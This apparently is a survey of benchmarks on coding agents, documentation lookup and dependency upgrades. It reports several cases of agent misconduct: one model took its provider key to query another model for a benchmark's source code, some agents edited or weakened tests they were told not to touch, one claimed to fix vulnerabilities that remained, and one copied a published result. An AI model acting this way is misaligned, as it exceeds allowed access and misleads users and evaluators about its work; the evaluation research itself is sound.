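The results for version 2.0 are very good, although some of the counts are small. The results for version 1.3 look very poor, but the grading probably explains part of the difference. Code that ran but triggered a deprecation warning counted as a failure, and these warnings were the most common problem for most of the strong models. Version 1.3 contained many deprecated features that version 2.0 removed. A summary of breaking changes may also have included little about features that were only deprecated.

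This test can't show how much the summaries helped, because Rasyidi and Faiz did not try repairs without them. All five models in the table also have training cutoffs after version 2.0 was released, so once they saw the error, they may have used what they learned about the new API in training. Their success is good evidence that strong models can repair outdated calls, but weaker evidence that they do so by following documentation.

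*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents models from relying on memory by using material they could not have known. Experts invented rules, manuals and data, altered existing ones, or chose very obscure ones, and wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on them. In a check without this material, a model solved less than 1 percent of the tasks. With the material, GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1 percent. Most of the tasks don't involve code, and the grading is strict, since an answer must meet all of a task's criteria, which average about 17.

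The failures again divide into ignoring and misusing the material, and one answer can do both. Better models ignored relevant information in a smaller share of their failed answers, with 55.3 percent for GPT-5.1 compared with about 66 percent for the weakest models. The share of failed answers that misused the material was similar for all ten models, at 60 to 66 percent. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) later tried twelve methods on the same tasks and found limited gains over supplying the full text.

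One of the tasks from Dou and colleagues closely resembles work with an unfamiliar library. The prompt contained documentation for an invented drone delivery system, and a user asked for an urgent flight with hazardous cargo using the function `force_launch_override()`. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function because it wasn't in the documentation. The model then wrote a safer plan but left out the documented call that requests permission to use the airspace, even though it mentioned the error code for flying without permission in its explanation. It also didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination, both of which were in the request.

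## Do agents look up documentation on their own?

An agent usually starts with a request and a repository, without the relevant documentation in its prompt. It has to decide whether to open the release notes, search the web or read the installed package. Cipollone and colleagues expect it to consult these sources only when it notices a gap in its knowledge. Logs of real sessions and tests with optional documentation give some idea of how often agents do so.

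### What agents read in real sessions

Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, analyzed 557 coding sessions that developers had chosen to share. About two thirds used Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent. The researchers broke each session into events, such as reading a file, editing code or running a test. Of 94,813 events, 3,033 (3.2 percent) involved documentation, and 56.7 percent of the sessions included at least one.

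In nearly half of these interactions, the agent was writing documentation. Another 1,615 were consultations, in which it read documents or searched for them.

| What the agent consulted | Consultations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files for agents | 545 | 33.7% |
| Agents' working notes | 382 | 23.7% |
| Configuration | 195 | 12.1% |
| Task descriptions and requirements | 129 | 8.0% |
| READMEs | 89 | 5.5% |
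| API references | 37 | 2.3% |
| Examples | 17 | 1.1% |
| Changelogs | 11 | 0.7% |
| Everything else | 210 | 13.0% |

Agents consulted API references about once every 15 sessions, which made up 1.3 percent of all interactions and 2.3 percent of consultations. They opened a changelog about once every 50 sessions. They mostly read instruction files and working notes. Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, hold standing directions for any agent that works on the project, and working notes are plans and logs that agents write for themselves. Both may mention library versions, but they are mainly about the project. An agent that trusts its old notes may also skip a lookup it needs.

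Gao and Chen identified documentation by file path, so they missed lookups on websites, in docstrings (descriptions inside the source code) and in instruction files that the harness loads at start-up. They also counted opening an installed package's source code as reading code rather than documentation. This can be the most useful lookup when a library has changed. For example, the installed copy of glob shows which names it exports. One family of agents handles files through shell commands, and it appeared to have no documentation interactions until the researchers extracted the file names from those commands.

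The sessions also cover ordinary development, most of which may have involved no unfamiliar API. Thirty-seven consultations of API references would be reasonable if only forty sessions had needed one but too few if hundreds had, and the study doesn't establish how many did.

### What prompts a lookup

Gao and Chen classified 70.2 percent of documentation interactions, which include writing documentation as well as consulting it, as self-initiated and 7.5 percent as responses to a failure. For consultations alone, the shares are 62.5 and 9.7 percent.

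"Self-initiated" is a weaker label than it sounds, because the researchers credited the agent or the needs of its current work whenever they found no failure, instruction or planning step in the four events before an interaction. An agent that opened a manual because of an error five events earlier would still count as self-initiated. More than half of the consultations also concerned instruction files and working notes, so the 62.5 percent figure is weak evidence of how often agents check an API without a reason to suspect it.

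The sessions also contain 2,034 failures, which include failed tests, failed builds and tool errors. The agent responded first by reading or searching code in 43 percent of them, by retrying the same action in 20 percent, and by reading documentation in 5.4 percent. Agents evidently don't turn to documentation routinely even after an explicit failure, though starting with the code is often sensible because an error message usually points to a line in it. Gao and Chen could follow up only 11 of the cases where the agent read documentation first. Of these, 7 ended in success, but the sample is too small to show whether reading documentation worked better.

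It is also hard to tell what agents did with what they read. They edited code within three events of a consultation 23.2 percent of the time, compared with 22.1 percent at other points in the same sessions. The difference was somewhat larger and statistically significant after adjusting for the stage of the work, so Gao and Chen call the link unresolved. Three events is a short window, since an agent may read a guide, think and look at several source files before writing anything.

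### An optional skill against a permanent index

Unlike logs, an experiment can show whether agents look up documentation when they need it, because the researcher knows which tasks require a lookup. Vercel, which makes the web framework Next.js, ran one in January 2026 and published it as *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*. The tasks used features new in Next.js 16, such as `'use cache'`, `connection()` and `forbidden()`, which Vercel says were not in the training data of models at the time.

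Vercel compared two ways of supplying the same framework's documentation. A skill is a package of instructions and reference material that an agent can open when it thinks it needs to. AGENTS.md, by contrast, is part of the model's context on every turn. Vercel did not paste the whole documentation into that file. It added an index of about 8 kilobytes, in which each line gives a folder and the documents inside it:

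```
|01-app/01-getting-started:{01-installation.mdx,02-project-structure.mdx,...}
```

The files themselves were in the project and matched the installed version of the framework. Above the list, Vercel told the agent to "prefer retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning" for Next.js tasks.

| Setup | Build | Lint | Tests | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
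| Optional skill | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(Lint is an automatic check for style problems and common mistakes.)

The optional skill made no difference to the overall result, and in 56 percent of cases the agent never opened it. Explicitly telling the agent to use the skill raised its use to more than 95 percent and the pass rate to 79 percent. The wording of that instruction also mattered. When Vercel told the agent that it must invoke the skill, the agent read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the project. In the `'use cache'` task, it wrote the page correctly but forgot the required setting in `next.config.ts`. An agent that explored the project before opening the skill got both right.

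### Why the index did better

Vercel theorizes that an index in AGENTS.md helps for three reasons: the agent never has to decide whether to look something up, the information is available on every turn, and the agent doesn't have to choose between reading the documentation before or after exploring the project.

Removing the decision to look up documentation can explain only some of the result. When Vercel told the agent to use the skill, it nearly always did, but it still failed a fifth of the tasks. Something else must account for the rise from 79 percent with the skill to 100 percent with the index. It might be the order of reading, as Vercel suggests, or the sentence in the index about preferring retrieval, which Vercel did not test separately. The index keeps the agent from overlooking the documentation, but it doesn't remove the decision entirely, because it lists file names without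 explanations and the agent still has to pick a document and open it.

The second row of the table is also odd because the optional skill didn't improve the pass rate, though the agent opened it in 44 percent of cases and it added 26 points when the agent nearly always used it. Perhaps the agent opened it on the wrong tasks, or the result may be due to chance, because the suite was small. The post doesn't give the number of tasks, but every pass rate in the table matches a whole number out of 19. If there were 19 tasks, the instructed skill and the index differ by four tasks.

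Vercel also has a stake in the result, because it wrote the framework, the documentation and the tests, and it publishes a command that installs the index. However, the result went against its engineers' expectation that skills would do best. The engineers also revised the test suite along the way and shortened the index from 40 to 8 kilobytes while checking that it still passed every test, so the index may do less well on other tasks.

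### Where skills and documentation came out closer

Wix's *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*, published in May, reports a less clear-cut comparison. Wix is a website builder, and its technical writers tested how well agents could program for its platform with different sources of information. In every setup, the agent had some documentation:

- the ordinary documentation site, which the agent reached through llms.txt, a plain-text index for language models
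- the same site after the writers had fixed problems that earlier agents had run into, such as a missing method call in an example
- skills, in some cases together with a tool that returns parts of the documentation on request

For tasks with Wix's command-line tool, the agents completed 67 percent with the ordinary documentation, 78 percent with skills, and 85 or 87 percent with the improved documentation (the post gives both figures). For tasks with Wix's web API, they completed 80 percent with either skills or the improved documentation.

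Skills did well when they were accurate, cutting the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) by 30 to 50 percent. Small mistakes removed this advantage. One skill included an instruction to build a component with a popular React library, although the project was already set up for Wix's own solution. The agent built the React version, ran into the mismatch and started again, using 94 percent more tokens than with the improved documentation. Wix also noticed that agents with a skill followed it closely and searched less for a simpler approach.

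This doesn't contradict Vercel's result, because the two companies measured different things. Vercel's agents could choose whether to use the skill, and often didn't. Wix gave its agents one source each and compared how useful the sources were, but didn't test a setup in which documentation was always in the context. The Wix figures are also less reliable. Each agent assessed its own work after the run, and Wix appears to have taken the completion rates from these assessments instead of from held-out tests. The people who ran the comparison also write the documentation that came out ahead, just as Vercel wrote Next.js.

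Academic work on AGENTS.md files is less encouraging than Vercel's 100 percent, and Gao and Chen call it unsettled. One study found that such files make agents more efficient, others found mixed effects on task success, and one found that random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones. The contents of the files may explain much of the gap between these results and Vercel's. A typical instruction file describes a project's conventions, many of which the agent could work out from the code. Vercel's index directed the agent to facts that the model could not have known, on tasks chosen because they depended on those facts.

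### The Next.js evaluations through 2026

Next.js has since built the idea into the framework. From version 16.2, the installed package includes the documentation for that version. From 16.3, the local development server adds a short notice to AGENTS.md by default if it detects a coding agent when it starts. The notice opens with "This is NOT the Next.js you know" and tells the agent to read the relevant guide before writing code. The stated reason for this design is that always-available context works better than retrieval on demand, with a link to the public Next.js leaderboard. The leaderboard compares agents with and without AGENTS.md, and only Vercel's January experiment compared AGENTS.md with a skill.

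The leaderboard, Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, covers code generation and migration tasks. These are some of its results from 17 March 2026, when it had 21 tasks:

| Model | Without AGENTS.md | With AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 52% | 86% |
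| MiniMax M2.7 | 52% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 52% |

All twelve agents in the March table scored higher with the documentation, and their average rose from 64 to 88 percent. The gain was smallest for GPT-5.4, which already scored high without it, and for MiniMax M2.7, even though that model had plenty of room to improve.

The second column may slightly overstate how much the documentation helps. According to a footnote, it shows the additional tasks that passed when agents had access to the documentation. If Next.js added those to the earlier passes, a task that an agent solved without AGENTS.md but failed with it would not count as a loss, so the second column could never be lower than the first. An agent that ignored the documentation would also benefit from a second try.

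In a later version of the table, whose newest dated result is from 16 October, five agents reached 100 percent without AGENTS.md. The scoring was pass@4, which counts a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds. An agent that solves a task half the time would therefore pass it with a probability of 94 percent. The older models' scores in this version can't be compared with those from March, because Next.js later added tasks that it never ran on these models, and the table counts those tasks as failures.

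Recent agents may have learned to look things up, but there are at least two other explanations. First, newer models have later training cutoffs, so their training data may now include features that were new to every model in January. Vercel was writing about these features in the same month that Anthropic gives as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5. Second, agents tested without AGENTS.md may still have documentation. If the test projects use version 16.2 or later, the guides are in the `node_modules` folder, and an agent that searches there for `cacheLife` could find the right page without AGENTS.md pointing to it. That would be a good lookup, but as in the js-wacz upgrade, a passing result wouldn't show whether the agent looked up the answer or remembered it.

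### First attempts on Nuxt

Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations* gives a better idea of how much repeated attempts matter for current models. Nuxt is a framework similar to Next.js, but based on Vue instead of React. The evaluations' table lists both overall and first-try success rates and includes models released in November 2026.

| Model | Success rate | First-try rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 97% |
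| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91% | 91% |
| MiniMax M3 | 88% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 75% |

On Nuxt's tasks, most of the strong agents get nearly everything right on the first attempt. The exception is GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 13 points higher with retries. If the Next.js agents behave similarly, retries probably account for only a small part of their perfect scores, although the tasks differ and the number of attempts may too. Nuxt's figures show that current agents can write code for the framework, but we can't tell where they got the knowledge because Nuxt publishes no comparison with and without documentation.

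### Finding an API and using it

The makers of Next.js and Nuxt score whether the code works. A benchmark for Rails, a Ruby web framework, also records whether the agent used what the framework already provides. The Rails Foundation commissioned it from the software company Evil Martians and began publishing results in August 2026 under the title *Agents on Rails*.

In the first report, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran eight models three times on each of 21 small tasks in Writebook, an existing Rails application, for a total of 504 runs. The tasks included bugs, security findings and feature requests. Each task's ideal solution uses one specific Rails API that the description never names. Held-out tests check only how the application behaves, so an agent can also pass by writing its own version of the function.

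The agents worked through a command line without internet access, so they couldn't open the online guides that a developer would normally use. They could still read Rails' code on disk, because the application can't run without it. Dementyev, Kryukov and Petrov (2026), who describe the test software, therefore slightly overstate the limitation when they write that it leaves an agent "alone with its inner Rails knowledge".

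The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, used the intended API in 35 percent of its runs, and the lowest-scoring, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in 8 percent. In most runs, the models therefore wrote their own code for something Rails could already do. Such code often works, but the project's owners have to maintain it.

A September update raised the record. Kryukov and Petrov reported 41 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and split the runs of three models into more detailed groups:

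| Runs out of 63 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled the API unprompted | 26 | 20 | 21 |
| Found it in output while working | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| Came across it but used something else | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Wrote its own version | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| Submitted no code | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The headline percentages count only the first row. With the second row added, Claude Fable 5.1 used the intended API in 56 percent of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 54 percent. The totals are close, but one model relied more on memory and the other more on what it found.

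The third row matters more for the question of lookups. In 29 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 came across the right API without having recalled it, and in 20 of those it did not use it. For Claude Opus 5, the figure was 15 of 29. Getting the agent to open the right file would not have been enough in those runs, because it had already seen the API's name and still used its own solution. Age does not explain the failures to recall an API either. `quote_column_name`, one of the functions that Claude Fable 5.1 recalled, is nearly as old as Rails' database layer, yet no earlier model had mentioned it unprompted.

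Runs that used the API did somewhat better. In the first report, runs that recalled it succeeded 92 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for runs with a handwritten replacement and 64 percent for runs that came across the API but used something else. Ignoring the API may not have caused those failures, because agents may search more on hard tasks and so be more likely to come across it. The advantage also doesn't hold across models. Claude Sonnet 5 recalled the API more often than the older Claude Opus 4.8 (25.4 against 15.9 percent) but solved fewer runs (44 against 50). Both differences rest on few tasks, and Kryukov and Petrov estimate the noise in the success rates at about five points either way.

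### More to read, or more time to think

Kryukov and Petrov also gave GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the first round, the Rails guides, the API documentation and pointers to the right places. Luna then used the intended APIs more often and wrote fewer replacements of its own, but its success rate barely changed. They give no figures for these changes. Raising the reasoning setting helped much more. Without extra documentation, Luna's success rate rose from 73 to about 86 percent at a higher setting and to 89 percent at a still higher one.

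In Vercel's experiment, by contrast, documentation raised the pass rate from 53 to 100 percent, probably because the tasks were different. An agent that doesn't know a Rails function can write an equivalent in ordinary Ruby and pass the tests, but it can't so easily write a substitute for `'use cache'`, which is part of how Next.js builds a page. Documentation should make the most difference to whether code works when the new API is the only way to do the job, as it is in many library upgrades because the old call has been removed. When several approaches work, documentation mainly affects which one the agent chooses. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the user cares about the code or only about the result.

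Success on the small Rails tasks is now close to its ceiling, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each solving 92 percent of runs in the September update. Scores are much lower on the benchmark's second stage, which has 20 feature requests for a larger application called Fizzy. Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra came first, with 35 percent at its default reasoning setting and 53 percent at the maximum. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 32 percent at both settings, although the maximum doubled its cost. The benchmark now also includes multi-step work in new and existing applications, according to Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI*.

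In the second stage, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash first appeared to solve 22 of 60 runs at maximum effort, which would have put it in second place. When Kryukov and colleagues read the logs, they found that the model had taken the key that connected the agent to its model provider and used it 604 times to query another model with web search, trying to find Fizzy's source code on GitHub. It did this without prompting, but it was looking for the finished application rather than documentation that would have helped it write the feature. Fourteen of the 22 successes came from runs with these queries. After the researchers blocked access to the key, the model solved 10 of 60 runs. They checked all of the roughly 2,300 recorded runs and found no other model that had tried this.

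## Can agents carry out real dependency upgrades?

To upgrade a dependency in a real project, an agent has to change the version number, find what the new version breaks and repair all the affected code. DepBench, the benchmark that contains the js-wacz upgrade, tests all three steps. Luo and colleagues built it from upgrades that human developers had already completed.

### From 4,660 pull requests to 203 tasks

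Luo and colleagues searched GitHub for pull requests opened by update bots. They kept those that changed a manifest or lockfile, included substantial human changes to the source code or tests, and were merged. The human changes suggest that the bot's change alone was not enough. The search produced 4,660 candidates.

A pull request can also contain changes that have nothing to do with the upgrade, so the researchers split each one into three patches:

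- The manifest patch contains the new version numbers and the updated lockfile.
- The repair patch contains the developer's changes to the code.
- The test patch contains the changed tests and the files they depend on, such as sample data and expected output.

They then installed, built and tested the project with four combinations of these patches. A candidate became a task only if every combination gave the required result.

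| Combination | Required result | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Original project | Pass | Projects that were already broken |
| Upgrade and new tests | Fail | Upgrades that need no repair, and tests too weak to notice that it is missing |
| Upgrade, repair and new tests | Pass | Tasks that even the developer's own repair doesn't solve |
| Repair and new tests, without the upgrade | Fail | Repairs and tests that don't depend on the upgrade |

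The last condition, the most unusual of the four, excludes tasks whose solution also works with the old library version. Suppose a developer upgrading a library also fixed an unrelated bug and added a test for it. That test would fail before the fix and pass after it, so the task could meet the other three conditions even though the fix doesn't need the new version. The glob upgrade meets the last condition because version 8.1.0 has no `globSync` to import.

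A mixed pull request can still qualify, because one test that needs the new library version is enough to make the last combination fail as required, even if another test checks something unrelated. A person and a language model therefore also read the test changes, and the researchers removed unrelated parts or dropped the candidate. Requiring that failure can also exclude genuine upgrades whose repair works with both the old and the new version, such as replacing a deprecated call with one that already existed, so DepBench probably contains fewer of these simple cases than ordinary maintenance does.

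The final set has 203 tasks: 68 in JavaScript (npm and Yarn), 65 in Java, 40 in Go, 20 in Rust and 10 in Python. In each task, the agent receives the project as it was before the upgrade and an instruction to upgrade. It can download packages and read documentation online, but the researchers blocked the project's repository and pull request pages. They also hid the developer's repair and the new tests.

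### How many upgrades the agents completed

Luo and colleagues tested three models in several harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and limits.

| Tasks solved out of 203 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI | 100 | 88 | 57 |
| Codex | 99 | – | – |
| OpenCode | 81 | 79 | 53 |
| Claude Code | 70 | 84 | 57 |

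The best combination, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, solved 49.3 percent of the tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 42 to 56 percent, calculated from the task counts. (The paper's abstract gives 104 solved tasks, which doesn't match its detailed results.) Sixty-five of the tasks were not solved by any combination.

With GPT-5.5, changing only the harness made a difference of up to 14.8 percentage points (95 percent interval: 8.3 to 21.0). This largest gap, between Copilot CLI and Claude Code, is unlikely to be due to chance. Copilot CLI and Codex were practically tied. The harness mattered much less for the other two models.

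Part of the gap seems to come from installation and build problems, timeouts, and runs that made no effective upgrade. GPT-5.5 had 38 failures involving installation or build problems in Claude Code, but only 9 in Copilot CLI. In OpenCode, it ran out of time in 36 runs and made no effective upgrade in 24, compared with 10 and 1 in Copilot CLI. But the number of runs with incomplete migrations was similar in all four harnesses, between 37 and 43.

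### Reading the code before the manual

The researchers also used automated labels to record how agents investigated each upgrade. Agents ran tests or builds in 83 percent of all 2,030 runs and inspected the library's API or source code on disk in 72 percent. They consulted documentation, release notes or migration guides in 30 percent, a higher rate than in the ordinary coding sessions that Gao and Chen studied, as one would expect when the task is an upgrade.

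How often agents consulted documentation varied greatly between combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.5 consulted it in 18 of its 203 runs in Copilot CLI and 97 in Codex, yet solved almost the same number of tasks in both. Gemini 3.5 Flash in Claude Code consulted it most often, in 120 runs, but solved only 57 tasks. These totals don't show that documentation is useless, because the models and harnesses differ and agents may read more when a task is hard. A fair test would compare similar runs with and without a lookup, but Luo and colleagues report only how often each combination looked things up.

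### Hard tasks and incomplete migrations

Upgrades were harder when the new tests checked several kinds of changed behavior. GPT-5.5 failed in all four harnesses on 29 of the 55 tasks whose test patches combined different behavioral changes, compared with 8 of the 47 whose patches changed only sample data or test setup. The best combination solved 42.3 percent of the 156 tasks that tested behavior directly. Its overall score implies that it solved 34 of the 47 data and setup tasks, or 72 percent, so that score somewhat overstates how well it handles changed behavior.

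One task upgrades OpenAI's JavaScript library from version 3 to version 4. The new version changes how a program creates a client and how it requests an answer. Correcting only the import is not enough to pass the new tests, which replace the client with a stand-in that has the version 4 structure.

Two models labeled the 1,262 failed runs, and a third settled their disagreements. A run could receive several labels.

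| Label | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete migration | 460 | 36.5% |
| Wrong behavior after the change | 397 | 31.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis of the cause | 361 | 28.6% |
| Installation or build failure | 215 | 17.0% |
| Out of time | 187 | 14.8% |
| No upgrade attempted | 154 | 12.2% |

In an incomplete migration, the agent upgrades the library but misses some of the code or files that have to change with it. The shares are rough because the two models agreed only moderately before the third was used (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52).

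The paper's main example of an incomplete migration is debatable. The program renoglaab uses a library for the code-hosting service GitLab, and version 1 of that library changed identifiers from `int` to `int64`. In both Copilot CLI and Codex, GPT-5.5 updated part of the code but left a helper function that converted the identifiers back to `int`. The held-out test required `int64` throughout, so it failed. However, the library's migration guide, which Luo and colleagues quote, explicitly allows developers to convert the values to `int`. The agents' repair was less thorough than the developer's, but it followed one of the guide's two options.

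A second example shows more clearly why documentation can matter. The ArcadeDB database project upgraded TinkerPop, the library that runs its graph queries. In the new version, adding one to the largest possible `long` number raises an error, and the upgrade guide describes this change. In both harnesses, GPT-5.5 wrote code to preserve the old behavior, so it failed the held-out test. Running more of the old tests would not have helped, because the project's existing test checked for the old result, and an agent that relied on it could easily have mistaken the intended change for a fault.

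### A skill for upgrades

After studying these failures, Luo and colleagues wrote a general skill called DepUpgrader. It tells the agent to do the following:

1. Confirm the target version in the manifest and lockfile.
2. Read documentation for that version, or the installed API, and write down each old form, its replacement and the evidence for it.
3. Search the project for every affected import, call and wrapper.
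4. Edit these consistently and leave compatible code alone.
5. Run the tests after the final edit and search again for old usage.

With the skill, GPT-5.5 solved 115 of the 203 tasks in Copilot CLI, up from 100, and 105 in Codex, up from 99. The paper reports relative gains of 15.0 and 6.1 percent, which equal 7.4 and 3.0 percentage points. The six-task difference in Codex could easily be due to variation between runs. Copilot CLI may have gained more because its agent rarely consulted documentation without the skill, but the experiment can't confirm this, since the skill also changes how the agent searches and tests. The researchers designed the skill around failures on these same tasks, so it may help less on others.

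### The dispute over BeyondSWE

Before building DepBench, Luo and colleagues audited the upgrade tasks in an existing benchmark, *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026). *BeyondSWE* contains 500 varied programming tasks, 178 of which are repairs after a library upgrade. In these repair tasks, the new version is already installed, and the agent receives a description of the problem that a language model wrote from the developer's pull request.

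Luo and colleagues found that in some of the tasks, the upgrade didn't cause the problem. For instance, a pull request might raise a version number while its tests check an unrelated bug fix. They also object that a description based on the solution may reveal which API to use, which files to edit or what kind of repair to make. This would make the task much easier, because finding out what changed is a large part of an upgrade.

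Chen, Meng and colleagues had taken precautions against both problems. Four engineers checked that each task was a genuine migration. In the prompt for writing descriptions, the researchers prohibited any mention of the fix, but they also requested error logs and expected behavior, which can narrow the search considerably. One description, for example, includes how a program fails with version 1 of OpenAI's Python library and what the repair must keep compatible. A user might well report a bug this way, but DepBench's agents get only an instruction to upgrade.

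Luo and colleagues also object that BeyondSWE doesn't consistently show that the code repair is both needed and sufficient. This seems too harsh, because BeyondSWE's builders ran the tests with the new library before and after applying the developer's repair. However, they don't describe DepBench's additional check, which runs the tests with the repair but without the upgrade. Luo and colleagues don't say how many tasks their objections affect, so the scores can't be corrected. They also give the number of upgrade tasks as 120, which is the number of repositories.

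The low scores suggest that the descriptions didn't give away most of the answers. Without a prompt encouraging web search, the best result was 44.4 percent, which both GPT-5.4 in Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in another harness reached. Adding that prompt raised GPT-5.4's score to 48.6 percent. In a separate comparison of eight models on the upgrade tasks, access to web search helped five and hurt three, with an average gain of only 1.3 points. Search results can mislead an agent that doesn't check the installed version, as happened in one Django task.

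### Related kinds of migration

Other benchmarks cover related problems. *RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to make old projects work in modern environments. *T2J-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had them rewrite machine-learning projects from PyTorch to JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. *XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) set the same kind of task but also changed the hardware. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on upgrades that remove known security vulnerabilities.

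| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepBench | 203 library upgrades | Held-out tests from the real upgrade | 56.7%, GPT-5.5 with DepUpgrader |
| BeyondSWE, upgrades only | 178 repairs after an upgrade | Existing tests and tests of the repair | 48.6%, GPT-5.4 |
| RepoRescue, Python | 193 old projects | Original tests, ignoring the agent's edits to them | 49.7%, GPT-5.2 |
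| RepoRescue, Java | 122 old projects | Original tests, ignoring the agent's edits to them | 71.3%, GPT-5.2 |
| T2J-Bench | 63 rewrites in JAX | Similarity to the original program's behavior | 0.723 out of 1, Claude Opus 5 |
| XStack | 20 rewrites in JAX | A working program that reaches a target result | 75%, Claude Opus 5 |
| VulnBump | 307 security upgrades | Installation, security scan, build and existing tests | 90.2%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

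The percentages can't be ranked against one another, since the tasks differ in difficulty and each benchmark has its own standard for success.

### Old projects in new environments

Lin and colleagues kept a project only if its tests passed in a reconstruction of its original environment and failed on Python 3.13 or Java 21 with modern libraries. The agent had to repair the source code without a description of the problem, and was told not to edit the tests, change dependency versions or install packages.

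Some agents edited the tests anyway, so the researchers scored the patches as submitted and again after reversing the test edits. For two models, they also repeated the task with a harness that prevented such edits.

| Python projects restored | As submitted | Test edits reversed | Test edits blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 51.8% | 49.7% | – |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 51.3% | 24.4% | 29.5% |
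| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 44.6% | 22.8% | 41.5% |

About 90 percent of the test edits were plausible adaptations, such as replacing an abandoned testing tool, and the rest skipped or weakened tests. Reversing the edits afterwards greatly understated Kimi's ability, because it could often find another repair when it had to, but hadn't needed to look for one in its first attempts.

GPT-5.2 was also the only system that did well on repairs requiring coordinated changes across a whole project. It passed all 14 such projects, while no model in Claude Code passed more than 2. The difference is probably real but exaggerated, because the researchers assigned difficulty levels based on successful repairs, so the comparison leaves out hard projects that no system repaired.

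A repaired project can pass its tests and still fail in use. Lin and colleagues tried 34 abandoned Python projects, all of which passed their tests after a repair, in realistic use, and only 22 worked. Of those 22, 12 had a relevant repair and no new fault that the researchers could find.

Two Java benchmarks resemble RepoRescue, but they mainly test upgrades to a newer version of the language. In MigrationBench, agents move whole projects from Java 8 to Java 17 or 21. *JMigBench* (2026) reports that the results are scored by whether the projects build and pass their tests. FreshBrew, the Java 17 benchmark on which OpenRewrite's rules finished only 7 percent of the projects, also requires agents to preserve test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Without that rule, an agent could pass by deleting failing tests.

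### Results with newer models

The rewrites from PyTorch to JAX offer evidence on models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Feng and colleagues run each new program without PyTorch installed and compare it with recorded results from the original:

```
reward = structure × (0.5 × numbers + 0.5 × behavior)
```

The structure score is the share of checks passed on the program's interface and its independence from PyTorch. The numbers score measures how closely individual calculations agree, and the behavior score measures how closely whole runs agree. The overall score is an average similarity, so 0.723 doesn't mean the agent finished 72 percent of the tasks. The researchers' own JAX versions scored 0.980.

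More work helped when the agent had a reliable way to check it. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.676 in OpenCode, the best ordinary harness, but asking it to continue for a second round lowered the score to 0.628. When a harness had the agent repeatedly run the original and new programs and compare them, the score rose from 0.632 after one round to 0.706 after two. The same method in Claude Code produced the top score, 0.723.

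Cai and colleagues observed something similar. Claude Opus 5 ran the experiment to the end and compared its result with the published one before submitting its work. It passed 15 of 20 tasks at an average cost of $92, while GPT-5.6-sol passed 9 at an average of $16. GPT-5.6-sol also judged the results, although the researchers checked many of its rejections by hand. Across all seven agents, it rejected 56 of the 102 results that had reached the numerical target. One agent had written the published number into its results beside its own.

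These checks only partly apply to library upgrades. A rewrite is judged against the original program's behavior, but a new library version may change behavior on purpose. An agent that preserved the old behavior in that case would repeat the mistake in ArcadeDB.

VulnBump is closer to ordinary upgrades. All of its agents used Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most of its authors work for Snyk, which sells a vulnerability scanner, and one of the agents is a Snyk product.

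| Upgrades passed | Claude Code | Claude Code with Snyk's scan | Snyk's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 307 | 59.6% | 77.5% | 90.2% |
| 189 minor and patch upgrades | 70% | 88% | 96% |
| 118 major upgrades | 42% | 61% | 81% |

These scores are higher than DepBench's partly because many of the tasks are easier. A script that only installed Snyk's recommended version passed 46.9 percent. VulnBump also relies on the project's existing tests, while DepBench adds held-out tests for the upgrade. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from the newer model.

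Claude Code rarely broke a project, often because it avoided the necessary upgrade. Without Snyk's scan, it failed 124 tasks, and in 70 of them it claimed to have fixed vulnerabilities that were still there. Snyk's database supplied both the recommended versions and the final check, which favors the two agents with access to it. But those two agents had the same model and the same findings and finished 12.7 points apart, so the harness made a large difference, as it did in DepBench. All three agents failed the same 23 upgrades, mostly to major versions of the Java frameworks Spring, Spring Boot and Dropwizard.

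### Were the changes new to the models?

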